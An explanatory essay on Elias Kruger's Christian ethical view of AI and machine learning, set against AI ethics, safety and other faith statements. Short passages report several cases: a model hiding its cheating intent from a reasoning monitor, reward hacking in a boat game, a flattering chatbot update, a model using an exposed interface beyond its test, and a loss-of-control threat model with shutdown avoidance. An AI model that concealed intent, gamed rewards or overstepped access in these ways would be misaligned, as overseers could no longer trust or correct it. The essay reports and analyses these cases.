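# Elias Kruger on AI risks and responsible development: a Christian ethical view

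## Elias Kruger, the AI Theology project and his account of machine learning

Elias Kruger is a data scientist who worked for the American bank Wells Fargo and founded AI Theology, a blog, podcast and online community on artificial intelligence and Christian faith. In 2023 AI Theology merged into AI and Faith, an interfaith network of technologists, ethicists and theologians. Kruger writes as a practitioner for general readers, and he is mostly hopeful about AI. Both his hopes and his worries rest on a technical claim about machine learning, which means building software that finds patterns in data or experience without anyone writing out each instruction. He argues that machine learning changes the computer from the servant it is under ordinary programming into something closer to a partner.

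### Career

Kruger was already blogging about AI when he was a Senior Data Scientist and vice president at Wells Fargo in Atlanta, according to an early, undated biography at Peaceful Science, a discussion forum on science and religion. Vice president is a common middle rank in American banks. A fuller biography from AI and Faith lists him as a Quantitative Analytics Manager with a master's degree in theology from Fuller Seminary and an MBA from Regent University, both Christian institutions. Such a mix of technical and religious backgrounds is not unusual at AI and Faith. Its *Our Experts* page, which listed 223 people in August 2026, also includes a former senior Microsoft executive who is an ordained Presbyterian minister.

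The clearest account of Kruger's work at the bank is Informa Connect's *Elias Kruger*, a speaker profile for FinovateSpring, a financial technology conference held in San Diego in May 2026. He led teams that built models for marketing and for personalization, which means deciding what each customer sees. He also started a programme in the United States and India that had analytics graduates work on the bank's own problems. This work applied methods that other people had developed, so he is well placed to describe how machine learning differs from ordinary programming in daily use, but less so to judge where AI research is going.

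Kruger has since left Wells Fargo. The conference profile describes him as a former leader there who now runs a consulting practice, apparently called Long-Range AI Consulting, for community banks, credit unions and financial technology firms that want to use AI responsibly in their planning. AI and Faith still listed him at Wells Fargo three months after the conference, but its entry repeats his older biography almost word for word, so it is probably out of date.

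### AI Theology and the merger

AI Theology began as Kruger's personal blog. A podcast, AI Theology (2022), followed, with nine episodes in 2022 and 2023. It was billed as covering AI ethics, "AI for good" and guest interviews. In the third episode, *Demystifying Christian Transhumanism*, Kruger talked with Micah Redding, founder of the Christian Transhumanist Association, about the belief that Christians can welcome technology that changes the human condition and how that belief shapes Redding's religious practice. AI Theology also had a Facebook community, with about 1,000 members by the end.

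AI and Faith, the organisation that absorbed this work, was older as a legal body and much larger. After a year of organising, a group led by the lawyer David Brenner filed papers to incorporate it in Washington State in October 2018. Volunteers ran it for its first years, and one person chaired the board and acted as director without the title. According to AI and Faith's *AI&F's Evolving Leadership*, by about 2022 it had more than 100 experts in ten countries and had joined the Partnership on AI, where technology companies and civil society groups work out guidance together.

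Kruger was already an Advisor to AI and Faith when it began to discuss a merger with AI Theology, early one June. After considering how much the two groups overlapped, their leaders decided to fold AI Theology completely into AI and Faith, the larger organisation. According to AI and Faith's merger announcement, AI Theology brought articles, a web portal, some additional experts and the Facebook group. Kruger joined the executive team. The announcement is undated, but AI and Faith's *Faithful AI*, an article about a book of short stories, puts the merger in the fall of 2023, which fits the last year of the podcast.

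On the August 2026 list, Kruger is an Advisor and has no executive role. According to AI and Faith's *About Us*, advisors counsel the board and the research fellows, supply content, give talks and maintain ties with partner organisations. The executive director is now Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian pastor and university lecturer. He told Princeton Theological Seminary that he wants to bring religious ethics into the development of AI and produce teaching materials for churches (*Greg Cootsona, MDiv '91, Brings Faith into the AI Conversation*). AI and Faith has also moved towards practical work on risk. In October 2025, it and the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, started a project to give pastors, imams and religious educators tools for helping their communities with the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its warnings about very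 powerful AI, supported the project, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025).

Kruger's own work since the merger has been mostly in audio and fiction. AI and Faith credits him as a producer on six of eight podcast episodes from August to November 2024 and as host of two. The two he hosted concerned stories from the anthology that the merger interrupted, one about a single mother who relies on a voice assistant to care for her newborn and the other about a repairman who looks after "Jesus kiosks", booths where people talk with a computer-generated Christ. The anthology's organisers had imagined four versions of the year 2045, based on how well humanity dealt with climate change and how far countries cooperated, and in early 2023 they held a writing contest for stories set in those worlds.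 The finished book, AI and Faith's *Faithful AI*, pairs eight stories with short essays by experts. An unsigned article about the book's origins includes the hope that technology will be "not just a tool, but a partner". The wording is very close to that of Kruger's essay on machine learning, though nothing shows that he wrote the line.

### What can be read of his writing

Little of Kruger's own writing on AI is available today, and what is available is short, informal writing for general readers, not research. The one complete essay that is certainly his is a piece of about a thousand words on machine learning, which AI and Faith republished from AITheology.com. It reports no experiment and cites no technical literature; its evidence is a worked example and a documentary film.

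The essay is undated, but Kruger wrote it in 2017 at the earliest and probably not long after. He mentions that a week earlier he had watched a documentary on Netflix about the computer program AlphaGo and its "recent triumph" over a human player of the board game Go. The match took place in 2016 and the film came out in 2017. ChatGPT was released several years later, so the essay is not a comment on chatbots.

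Two further essays on the AI and Faith site would add a good deal to this account if Kruger wrote them, but their authorship is unconfirmed, so neither can count as evidence of his views. One is a reply to the journalist Sigal Samuel on robot priests, which welcomes AI's influence on theology. The other, *Consulting an Oracle*, concerns generative AI and idolatry, which means giving a made thing the trust or worship due to God. The conference profile also lists Kruger as co-author of papers on ethical AI and editor of a book, which may well be the anthology, but gives no titles. His podcast episodes are much better evidence of his interests than of the views he would defend, since a host's job is to draw out the guest.

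So an account of Kruger's view has to lean heavily on one essay, and the essay leans on one example.

### Two ways to make a computer win at Pong

Pong is an early Atari game in which each player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to knock a ball past the other player. Kruger half apologises for choosing it, explaining that he was preparing a camp for middle-schoolers and couldn't think of anything better. It is a good example because the game is simple enough to show both methods in full.

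In ordinary programming, a person plays Pong many times, works out what wins, and writes those strategies as code. One rule might move the paddle up when the ball is above its middle and down when the ball is below it. That rule fails against a fast ball that bounces off the top wall, so she adds another, and then another for when the paddle is already at the edge. Kruger imagines this taking countless hours. Somebody wrote the rules behind every move the finished program makes, so its bad moves come from rules that are wrong or missing.

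This is why he calls the computer a "blind servant". His second example is the software behind his own blog. When he clicks "Publish", his text appears on the web. He doesn't know how this happens, but a programmer had to think through what a user would want and spell out each step. He writes that without those instructions the computer is "just a box of circuits".

In the second method, the person writes some initial code and then watches the computer's progress. The computer plays the game millions of times, using its past games to raise its score, until it wins consistently. Kruger ends his explanation there, with a "Voila", and does not explain how playing turns into skill, which is the step that most needs explaining.

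The technique that fits his description is reinforcement learning, a term he does not use. In a simple version, the program takes in the picture on the screen and runs it through a long formula that contains many adjustable numbers, known as weights. Out comes a probability, say 50 per cent, of moving the paddle up. At the start the weights are random, so the paddle jitters about and loses almost every point. When a point ends, the program registers +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and then goes back over each move it made and shifts every weight a little:

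new weight = old weight + (step size) × (result) × (slope)

The step size is a small fixed number the programmer picks. The slope measures how the logarithm of the probability of that move would change if the weight went up slightly, so it shows which way to push the weight to make the move more likely. The result is +1 after a won point, which pushes the weight in that direction, and −1 after a lost point, which pushes it the opposite way. Moves made before a won point therefore become a little more probable in similar situations, and those made before a lost point a little less.

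The method is crude because a point won by luck rewards every move played in it, including the bad ones. The luck averages out only over a very large number of games, which is why Kruger speaks of "millions". The method also leaves the strategy spread across the weights, not written in any line of the finished program, so, as Kruger warns, people cannot always tell why the machine made a particular move.

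### How far "partner" fits

Kruger uses the word "learning" for two reasons. First, the programmer only sets "the parameters for how the learning will occur", and the algorithm does the learning. Second, a trained program can pick up patterns that, in his view, a human mind could never have learned, whereas a hand-written program can contain only what its author already knew.

The first reason is sound, but it does not fully justify the word "partner". A computer that applies the update rule above is still following instructions, just as it would be if it applied "if the ball is higher, move up". The difference is that the instructions now describe how to get better at playing instead of how to play. Kruger's own verb for what the person does, "outsources", seems more accurate, because the person still chooses the game, decides that the score is what counts and says when to stop. People usually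 expect a partner to have some say in what the work is for, and a Pong program has none.

Kruger overstates a good point about discovery. Go players have studied the moves of programs like AlphaGo and adopted some of them, so at least some of what the machines found was within human reach once it had been found. It would be safer to claim that machine learning finds patterns people had missed and might have gone on missing. That still distinguishes it from the blog software with its "Publish" button, and it supports his more careful statement in the introduction that computers come to act "more like partners" in finding new knowledge. The stronger sense of "discovery" matters to him mainly at the end of the essay, where he extends the contrast to the relation between human beings and God.

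### What has changed since the essay

Kruger was broadly right in predicting that machine learning, not the AI of science fiction, would change how people use computers. Nearly everything now called AI comes from machine learning. He attributed its rise to better hardware, but huge datasets and better training methods also mattered.

Kruger's picture of a machine that teaches itself by play describes only part of machine learning. A bank's marketing models usually learn from records of thousands of past offers, each marked with whether the customer accepted, and the software works out what the acceptances had in common. Even AlphaGo learned only partly by playing against itself. Its makers first trained it on games between strong human players, then had it play itself, and combined the result with a hand-designed search procedure.

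Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ even more from the Pong story. A model first adjusts its weights to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of human writing. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. A later stage is more like Pong, because the model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose answers software can check, and its weights shift towards whatever worked. People write the text, rate the replies and decide what counts as a good answer throughout this process, so "only monitors" understates their role.

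Computers that learn are now also given instructions, which Kruger's contrast does not allow for. People tell a language model what to do in ordinary sentences, and developers train it to comply. It will write a Pong program of the old kind, with every rule spelled out, if asked. Such a system learned in the way Kruger associates with a partner but mostly follows instructions, so how a computer acquired its abilities no longer determines which of his two words describes it.

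## The harms Kruger sees in AI, compared with the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety

The danger Kruger explains most clearly is opacity. Because the algorithm does the learning, which is the feature of machine learning he admires, its builders may not know why it reached a particular answer. In a later essay, he warns that people will trust generative AI too much, which he calls a form of idolatry. These worries overlap only partly with those of AI ethics, which studies present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and of AI safety, which studies how to keep capable systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm.

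### Opacity and AlphaGo

In the essay on machine learning that AI and Faith republished, Kruger draws on the AlphaGo documentary. He was struck that the program's coders "could not always tell why the computer was making a certain move", and that at times the computer "seemed delusional to human eyes". He concludes that as people transfer learning to the machine, "we may be at the mercy of the algorithm".

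Kruger doesn't say which moves he had in mind, but two famous moments in the match fit his description. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it turned out to be excellent and AlphaGo won. In the fourth game, after a surprising move by the human champion, Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played several moves that looked senseless and were, and it lost. Observers couldn't tell the good move from the bad ones until play had continued for a while. This supports Kruger's worry better than his own wording does, since a program that was baffling but always right would do little harm.

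AlphaGo's makers could read every number inside the program. They could look up, for instance, that it put the chance of a human playing the 37th move at about one in ten thousand. They could also see which continuations it had examined and how highly it rated each one. What they could not see was why a rating was high. A network of this kind passes the board position through many layers of small calculations, each of roughly this form:

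output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The x's are numbers from the layer before, the w's are the weights that training set, and the output goes to the next layer. No single weight stands for a reason that a Go player might give, such as "it protects the corner", because training adjusted millions of weights together, each by tiny amounts, towards whatever won.

Researchers can now partly interpret what happens inside such networks. In language models, they look for patterns of internal activity that appear when the text concerns a particular subject, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes. A change is good evidence that the pattern helped produce the answer. But the method usually explains only part of a calculation.

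Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which AlphaGo never did. This helps developers understand them, but the written reasoning can leave out what matters. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Kruger's claim still holds because developers, though they can read far more than AlphaGo's makers could, cannot always tell why a model did what it did.

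Opacity alone does not put people "at the mercy of the algorithm", because they can keep a check on a machine they don't understand as long as they can see whether its results are good. In Go, the final score shows whether the machine played well. But when software advises an employer to reject an applicant, nobody finds out how well that person would have done the job, so a bad decision can look just like a good one.

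### Bias, which Kruger leaves out

Kruger does not discuss bias in either essay. This is a large gap, because bias is among the best-documented harms of the kind of software he describes, and a bank's models can be biased as easily as any others.

Hiring provides some of the strongest evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* summarises a study of 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications to 150 employers in 11 sectors. The employers all used the same outside vendor's tool, whose machine learning models labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend". The study found that the tool increased racial bias and led to the same people being rejected wherever they applied. The applicants took a game-based assessment, and co-author Dan Jurafsky told Stanford University (2026) that he was surprised to find such systems still biased against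 Black and Asian applicants. About 90 per cent of employers now use AI somewhere in hiring.

Applicants are more likely to be rejected by every employer when employers share a screening tool. Suppose that five employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given person is about 3 per cent. If all five follow a single tool that always gives the same verdict, the chance is 50 per cent. Real employers fall somewhere in between, but the more of them rely on one vendor, the less a second application improves a rejected person's chances.

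Opacity did not stop researchers from detecting the bias in the study, because they could look at the pattern of recommendations. It does matter to an individual applicant, who has no such pattern to look at and needs a reason. American law already entitles a person refused credit to the specific reasons. An opaque model makes these harder for a lender to provide, so Kruger's bank experience would have given him a better example here than Go.

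Other Christian writers address bias directly. *Battling AI Bias*, an essay from the Jesuits' Social Justice and Ecology Secretariat, treats it as social sin, meaning wrong built into institutions and shared habits as well as individual choices. The essay borrows three categories from the theologian Kristin Heyer. "Structure" covers the power of those who develop and deploy AI with little regulation, "culture-ideology" covers the story that AI is more objective than people, and "responsibility and habitude" covers how biased systems shape the way their users see others. The second category is close to Kruger's worry about trust, but the first concerns who holds power over whom, which he hardly discusses.

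Church Life Journal's *The Image and the Idol* connects bias with idolatry, which is also Kruger's theme. It observes that everyone has to simplify reality in order to act, so bias in one sense is unavoidable. In its account, a useful simplification becomes an idol when people begin to mistake it for the thing itself. A hiring score fits that description well. Kruger could have made a similar argument about bias, but he applied his ideas about idolatry to chatbots.

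### Generative AI as an idol

Kruger wrote *Consulting an Oracle* in the year after ChatGPT's release. AI and Faith prints his name and biography beneath the essay, and a reader's comment from December 2023 addresses him by name. He revised a contrast from an earlier essay to reflect ChatGPT's arrival, saying that AI has gone "from an obedient slave to an intelligent partner". The earlier essay already counted a program that had learned to play Pong as a partner. In *Consulting an Oracle*, he seems to reserve the word for systems that do creative work.

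Kruger writes that no sin is more pervasive in the Hebrew scriptures than the worship of false gods, and that Christians inherited this sensitivity to idolatry. After the Enlightenment, they began to look for idols among ideas such as progress, technology and government. Since few people now bow to statues, Kruger redefines idolatry in terms of where people put their trust. It means attributing "ultimate value where it does not belong", or giving undue affection to ordinary, temporary things.

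Kruger worries more about the subtler danger of people trusting chatbots uncritically than about the most obvious form of AI idolatry, the belief that AI can solve every problem. He thinks few people hold that belief apart from a minority of "secular transhumanists", and he cites a Pew survey in which 85 per cent of Americans were concerned or ambivalent about AI's effect on society. A search engine returns a list of links, while a chatbot replies in fluent sentences, so using it comes to feel like dealing with another person, and its eloquence can make an absurd idea sound true. Combined with the old vice of acedia, which he glosses as laziness, this leads people to accept answers at face value and hand over their critical thinking to a model prone to confabulation, the fluent production of falsehoods.

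Pope Leo makes a similar argument in his encyclical on AI. According to Case and VanderWeele's *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, he warns that overreliance can weaken creativity, judgment, knowledge and real relationships, especially when people mistake a machine's output for neutral truth. He also judges AI by social principles such as the common good and solidarity, while Kruger mainly addresses the "morally inattentive individual", who can presumably do better by paying attention.

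It is less clear that overreliance is always idolatry. A student who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay has probably not given the chatbot ultimate value, and she may not even believe the answer. Kruger's definition of idolatry as undue affection is loose enough to cover her, but it would also cover most bad habits. The concept is more useful when someone asks a chatbot whether to end a marriage and does whatever it advises. That person has given a machine a kind of trust that Jews and Christians think it should not have, even if the advice is good. An account of AI errors alone would miss this, so the concept of idolatry does add something, though in fewer cases than Kruger suggests.

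Kruger comes closest to discussing manipulation when he considers companion chatbots. He fears that people will replace friends and even romantic partners with agents "maximized to extract profit and information out of unsuspecting customers". He compares these chatbots with pornography, excessive gaming and social media, but thinks their appeal will be much stronger because they can act as the other person in a relationship. He names no specific product and gives no figures on how many people have replaced relationships in this way.

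The mechanism is plausible all the same. In the Pong example, training makes moves more probable when they lead to points. A company could similarly train a chatbot by rewarding minutes of conversation instead of points, and responses that kept people talking would become more common. Nobody would have to instruct the chatbot to flatter users or exploit their loneliness. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The episode supports Kruger's concern partly because OpenAI hadn't intended to make ChatGPT flatter people.

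Kruger returned to the subject as host of the podcast episode on parenting with AI. According to AI and Faith's article on the anthology, the voice assistant in that story gives the mother company and practical help but also makes her uneasy. This picture is more balanced than his essay's, where companion chatbots appear only as a threat.

Kruger also comes closest to discussing surveillance in the phrase about extracting information. *AI and Unfreedom*, from the Ethos Institute, a Christian institute in Singapore, makes a more developed case. It argues that the culture of monitoring that AI encourages endangers "negative liberty", Isaiah Berlin's term for freedom from interference. Kruger describes a different harm. Someone who tells a companion app her secrets does so willingly and without obvious interference, but the company wrongs her by using her affection to obtain what she would not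 otherwise have told it. A worker whose employer tracks her all day may feel no affection for the system, so Kruger's account of misplaced trust does little to explain the harm to her.

### Worship and certainty

Kruger's last example of AI idolatry is literal worship. He thinks it "not far-fetched" to expect religions built on AI as it becomes more like artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. People would consult AI idols for guidance. He says one such movement already exists but does not name it. The best-known candidate is Way of the Future, a church founded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski. The reader who commented on the essay feared that people would ask AI what Christ might think and skip the hard parts of religion, such as prayer, repentance and fasting. That seems more likely, since people could do it without starting a new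 church.

James McGrath, a New Testament scholar, similarly argued in September 2026 that the worship of AI is a greater worry than its rebellion. Kruger would probably agree about which danger is greater, but he discusses worship in only one paragraph of his essay, and he is mostly concerned with people who wouldn't think of themselves as worshipping anything.

He then criticizes his own readers. Religious people who congratulate themselves on seeing through AI may have an idol of their own, which he calls "the idolatry of certainty and pre-established worldviews". His example is religious leaders who hurry to defend human uniqueness against any machine that imitates a human ability. He objects that they would sooner protect a belief than look at new evidence, whether or not they are right.

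This is the most original part of the essay and the easiest to misuse. Kruger is right that a belief can be true and still be held for bad reasons. But if a theologian has studied the evidence and still concludes that machines lack something essential to persons, he should answer her argument rather than diagnose her motives. He offers no way to distinguish her firmness from rigidity. His first warning has the same problem, because openness to new technology and misplaced trust in it can feel very similar to the person who has them.

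His remedy is similarly general. He asks readers to steward AI towards human flourishing with "humble hearts and open minds", and to consider what they might learn and may have to let go. He proposes no audit, law or design rule. This may be enough to start addressing overreliance, because people can change how they use a chatbot. But it would not help the rejected job applicants in the Stanford study, who never chose to use the tool.

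### Loss of control

AI safety researchers worry especially about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Kruger has not argued against this view, though he can appear to oppose it. His remark about "Sci-Fi like scenarios" in the earlier essay concerns what will change computing and does not rank risks. He comes closer to arguing against it in *Consulting an Oracle*, where he notes that creative AI has revived the questions of AGI and of whether machines are becoming self-aware, and says that dwelling on them "misses the point of the challenges we face". He does call AI's destructive potential terrifying, but he is thinking of tools in "the wrong hands" and does not discuss a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

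Likewise, none of the four versions of 2045 used in planning the anthology depends on whether people keep control of AI. One of the stories, "Project Grace", does feature a system close to AGI. It is having an existential crisis, and a burned-out pastor helps it.

Other Christians have raised the extreme risks. At a September 2025 conference, lead Episcopal convener Lorenzo Lebrija described a worst case in which AGI breaks social systems so quickly that it leads to the end of humanity. Episcopal News Service's *Faith leaders bring ethical concerns, curiosity to AI debate at multi-denominational conference* (2025) reports that he asked whether the church should stand up and say "that's not a good road to go down". Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* lists two dangers, extinction through superintelligence and world domination by bad actors who use AI. Kruger acknowledges a danger similar to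 the second.

Kruger mentions the singularity, the supposed point at which AI becomes superintelligent, as an article of faith among transhumanists. CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences in Berkeley, instead asks how realistic it is, and puts this first in a list of ten questions for ethicists and public theologians. Some people may well treat the singularity as a religion, but that has no bearing on whether superintelligent machines are coming, so CTNS's question is the better one.

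The strongest AI safety argument starts from the fact that training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. It doesn't depend on a singularity or a self-aware machine. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to finish the race. Instead, the program scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while the boat crashed and caught fire. A more capable system with access to real computers and money could pursue a slightly wrong goal much further, and it may have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would keep it from finishing its task. Its developers might not notice in time, because they can't fully interpret what it has learned.

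Kruger makes half of this argument when he warns about opacity. Safety researchers add that the system may have learned the wrong thing and may be able to act on it. They would also agree with him that self-awareness is mostly irrelevant, since the boat had none.

There is still a good case for Kruger's priorities. The dependence he discusses already affects people, as does the bias he neglects, and neither requires further advances in AI. Catastrophic loss of control depends on several further steps, each of which people might prevent. His readers are also mostly churchgoers and clergy, who can do something about how their communities use chatbots but very little about how a laboratory trains its models. Misplaced trust could also lead to loss of control, if people hand decisions to AI because it sounds wise and later cannot take them back.

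A 2024 incident offers a small test of both positions. In its system card for the o1 model, which reports on safety testing, OpenAI described a security exercise in which the model had to break into a target program and retrieve hidden text. A bug had prevented the target from starting. The model scanned the test network, found a control interface that a configuration mistake had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the text. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expected. But it also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible and used them in an unexpected way.

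The incident is evidence against treating unplanned action by AI as science fiction. A model did something its testers had not planned, using abilities that came from ordinary machine learning, the technology Kruger told his readers to watch. The incident fell well short of loss of control, since the behaviour did no harm and OpenAI could still examine what had happened. Human error also played a large part, as it does in most accidents with older technology.

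It also fits badly with a choice between worship and rebellion. Nobody was worshipping the model, and it was trying to complete the task its testers had set rather than rebelling.

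## What Christians and technologists owe one another in developing AI

Kruger asks Christians to steward AI towards human flourishing but says little about how they should share that work with the people who build it. The unsigned AI and Faith essay replying to Sigal Samuel on robot priests gives a fuller answer. Its writer, who may not be Kruger, thinks technologists should accept a purpose beyond profit and Christians should learn to engage with AI instead of fearing it. Kruger's own contribution is his argument, in the religious half of his machine-learning essay, that God may want partners rather than blind servants.

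### From intelligence to duty

Samuel had written that theology shapes the AI people create and that AI will shape theology in return. The AI and Faith writer welcomes this, and begins by rejecting the idea that technology is separate from humanity. The writer calls AI "nothing more than an extension of human intelligence" and says "the outcome is the same" whether neurons or silicon do the work. Doing theology in a world with AI is, on this view, simply doing theology with intelligence.

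The writer says that God made the world through intelligence, by giving nature purpose and direction, and that a Christian can believe this while accepting evolution. If God used intelligence to create people, and people now use theirs to create robots and digital assistants, then AI continues God's creation.

Kruger argues that technology should serve "the flourishing of all life on this earth", and that technology that doesn't is sinful in the sense of "missing the mark". The New Testament's Greek word for sin shares a root with a verb for missing a target. On this view, extending intelligence is not enough to justify building a machine, since any clever machine does that. Developing AI for its own sake or to maximize profits is wrong even if the product works perfectly, so theology must inform the development of AI.

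The last step needs more support. Many people with no religion also think technology should serve life, so the need for a purpose does not by itself show a need for theology.

The first step claims more than the argument requires. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, begins by distinguishing AI's intelligence from that of humans. The note also treats technological progress as part of God's plan, according to the St. Louis Review's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says*, but it calls AI an extension of human "power". That word is safer because a crane extends human power without thinking, and people are still responsible for what they do with it.

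### What each side would have to do

The rule against maximizing profit does not forbid making one. Suppose a bank's model must choose between two loan offers. The first earns the bank $100 and causes the customer no trouble. The second earns $120, but $60 of that comes from late fees she did not expect. A model trained only to maximize revenue picks the second. The bank could instead train it on a different score:

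score = revenue − (weight × harm to the customer)

With a weight of one half, the second offer scores 120 − 30 = 90, so the first offer ranks higher. The engineers cannot determine from the data what the weight should be or what counts as harm. Somebody has to decide, and theology, or any other account of what is good for people, could affect the product through those decisions. If a company professes a higher purpose but leaves the weight at zero, the product stays the same.

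Gretchen Huizinga (2022) argues in her doctoral dissertation, *Righteous AI*, that Christian developers should first ask whether to build a system at all. She concedes that if a known aggressor is building it, they may have to build it too, under strict limits. Businesses face a milder version of this problem, because a lender that gives up late fees may fall behind one that keeps them. One engineer acting on conscience can't fix that. A law binding both lenders might, but the robot priests essay does not discuss law.

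Christians should move from "paralyzing fear to hopeful engagement". This has to include learning how AI works, since people who don't understand it would be of little use to an engineer. Kruger also wants some people to do both jobs, as "priest-technologists and pastor-scientists". He comes close to being one himself, with a theology degree and years of work at a bank.

Huizinga's interviews suggest why such people are scarce. One engineer recalled sitting in a cubicle after forty technical courses and wondering what any of it had to do with his faith. Another interviewee thought hundreds of Christian ethicists and theologians were working on these questions but the world needed tens of thousands. However, a pastor on an AI company's payroll has a reason to endorse its products, a risk of combining the roles that the essay overlooks.

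### Robot priests

The essay's test case is the robot priest, which the writer calls "a good start". Robots should augment human clergy by filling in when nobody is available or by adding something to a ceremony. The German Protestant robot BlessU-2 fits this description well because it added to the work of human pastors. It gave more than 10,000 blessings to mark the 500th anniversary of the Reformation in 2017, according to an article from the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC).

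The essay closes by quoting Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, who describes the relationship between humans and AI as "partnership, not replacement". But in The Irish Catholic's *Robot priests and other heresies*, she questions whether ordination really changes a priest's being and says AI challenges Catholicism "to move toward a post-human priesthood". She also points out that a robot could not commit sexual abuse. Someone with these views has little reason to accept AI that augments people but reject AI that replaces them.

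Other Catholics think a robot could not do the job at all. Mind Matters' *Are Robot Pastors the Answer to Religion's Decline?* (2019) quotes Sister Mary Christa Nutt, who says that robots have no intellect or will to cooperate with God's grace. Her objection counts against the essay's claim that the outcome is the same whatever does the thinking. In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve a penitent, so a robot could not do so even if it recited the words perfectly. The objection has less force against a machine that reads a psalm aloud or explains when Lent begins.

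Even explaining doctrine turned out to be hard. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released an AI character called Father Justin, which ran into trouble over questions such as whether Gatorade, which is not valid for baptism, could be used in an emergency. Christianity Today recounts that the group then demoted the character to "lay theologian". The new title no longer falsely implied that it was ordained, but it could still mislead people about baptism. Catholic Answers exists to explain Catholic teaching, so it can't have been short of theologians, but it also needed someone to test the software's answers.

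### Can an extension surprise its owner?

Kruger's machine-learning essay raises a problem for the robot priests essay. If machine learning finds patterns that no human mind could have learned, and its builders can't always explain its answers, it is an odd extension of human ability. A telescope extends sight, but the astronomer knows how it works and can check it against another one.

Both claims can be true if "extension" only describes where AI comes from, since people designed the training method and produced most of the data. But the writer also uses the word to reassure, and argues that AI's influence on theology "should not be a source of fear" because AI is not independent of humanity. That does not follow, because children come from their parents and still do things their parents neither intended nor understand. The writer admits that technology involves error and malice. This covers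 careless builders and bad users, but not a system that has learned something its careful builders failed to notice.

The hope that AI will reshape theology has the same gap. AI might improve theologians' thinking by raising hard questions, such as what it means to be made in God's image if machines can reason. Or millions of people might gradually absorb their idea of God from chatbots without any theologian having considered the change. Lifeway (2026), the Southern Baptist publisher, accepts in its statement on AI that such tools "shape our perception of God", but treats this as a reason for caution. The robot priests essay gives good reasons to welcome the hard questions AI raises, but hardly any to welcome a gradual drift in belief.

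### Whose theology?

If theology must inform AI, someone has to choose which theology. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Huizinga quotes, thinks religious systems are poor candidates for a global ethic of technology because they reach only their own believers. Christians have responded to this problem in quite different ways.

The ERLC spoke explicitly for evangelicals in *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, released in Washington in April 2019. The statement had about 65 initial endorsers, according to Christianity Today (2019). Its twelve articles set out what the signers affirm and deny. Baptist Standard's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence* reports that they affirm the use of AI to inform moral decisions because it is a tool that handles data so well. They deny that its use is morally neutral and hold that AI does not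 deserve people's hope, worship or love.

Some readers found the statement too narrow. In the ERLC's *Nine months later*, the project's leader replies that this was deliberate, since the drafters did not claim to speak for all evangelicals, let alone all Christians. That is a fair answer to Vallor, because a group can join a public argument without trying to settle it. But the leader also wants to ground the principles in "the unchanging Christian faith". On this view theology judges AI and AI at most prompts old questions, which leaves little room for the robot priests essay's idea that each can inform the other.

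Kruger's complaint about the idolatry of certainty might apply here, but he does not appear to have responded to the statement. The closest parallel to the mutual duties in the robot priests essay comes from the biologist Joshua Swamidass and the Peaceful Science forum. In *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), Swamidass welcomes the idea that scientists should not be the only people with a say. In the forum's thread *Southern Baptist Statement of Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, a participant who is evidently Swamidass adds that theologians should learn more before they comment. Another participant suggests that scientists spend time with ethicists, if not theologians, to learn more about what it means to be human.

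Jewish and Christian leaders looked for common ground in the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, which they signed in Rome in October 2025. EPPC (2025), a Washington think tank whose president signed, says the American Security Foundation hosted the summit and organised the statement, so it was not a Vatican document, though the theologian Ted Peters writes in Patheos that the group met at the Vatican's invitation. The signers ask for accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and respect for human dignity and the common good, all of which an atheist could accept.

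Their reasons are still religious. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes their belief that people, made in God's image, have a "capacity to co-create with the Divine". This is close to the robot priests essay's view of creation, but the signers are much more cautious about machines and don't want them as partners. They want nobody to develop superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, until there is agreement that it is safe, controllable and wanted by the public. They also reject AI systems that replace religious authorities. They write that AI can truly serve humanity only "by remaining a tool for humans".

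The statement's signers invoke the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as a precedent. Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher who took part in the discussions behind it, liked to report that people with opposed beliefs could agree on the list of rights so long as nobody asked them why. Such agreements are weak in hard cases, where the reasons matter again. Huizinga finds that Christians disagree even about autonomous weapons. Many Catholics want a total ban, while other Christians think that a country may need such weapons to defend itself.

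Huizinga argues that secular principles, even when they become law, are "necessary but insufficient" for good AI. In her view, people can learn from ethics that they should be good, but religion also gives them a reason to be good and the power to do it. Without these, she thinks the desire for money and power wins out over principles. She answers objections like Vallor's by arguing that a secular framework is itself a religious one that favours atheism, so leaving religion out is not neutral. She wants religious voices added to the discussion but says she does not want a "techno-theocracy".

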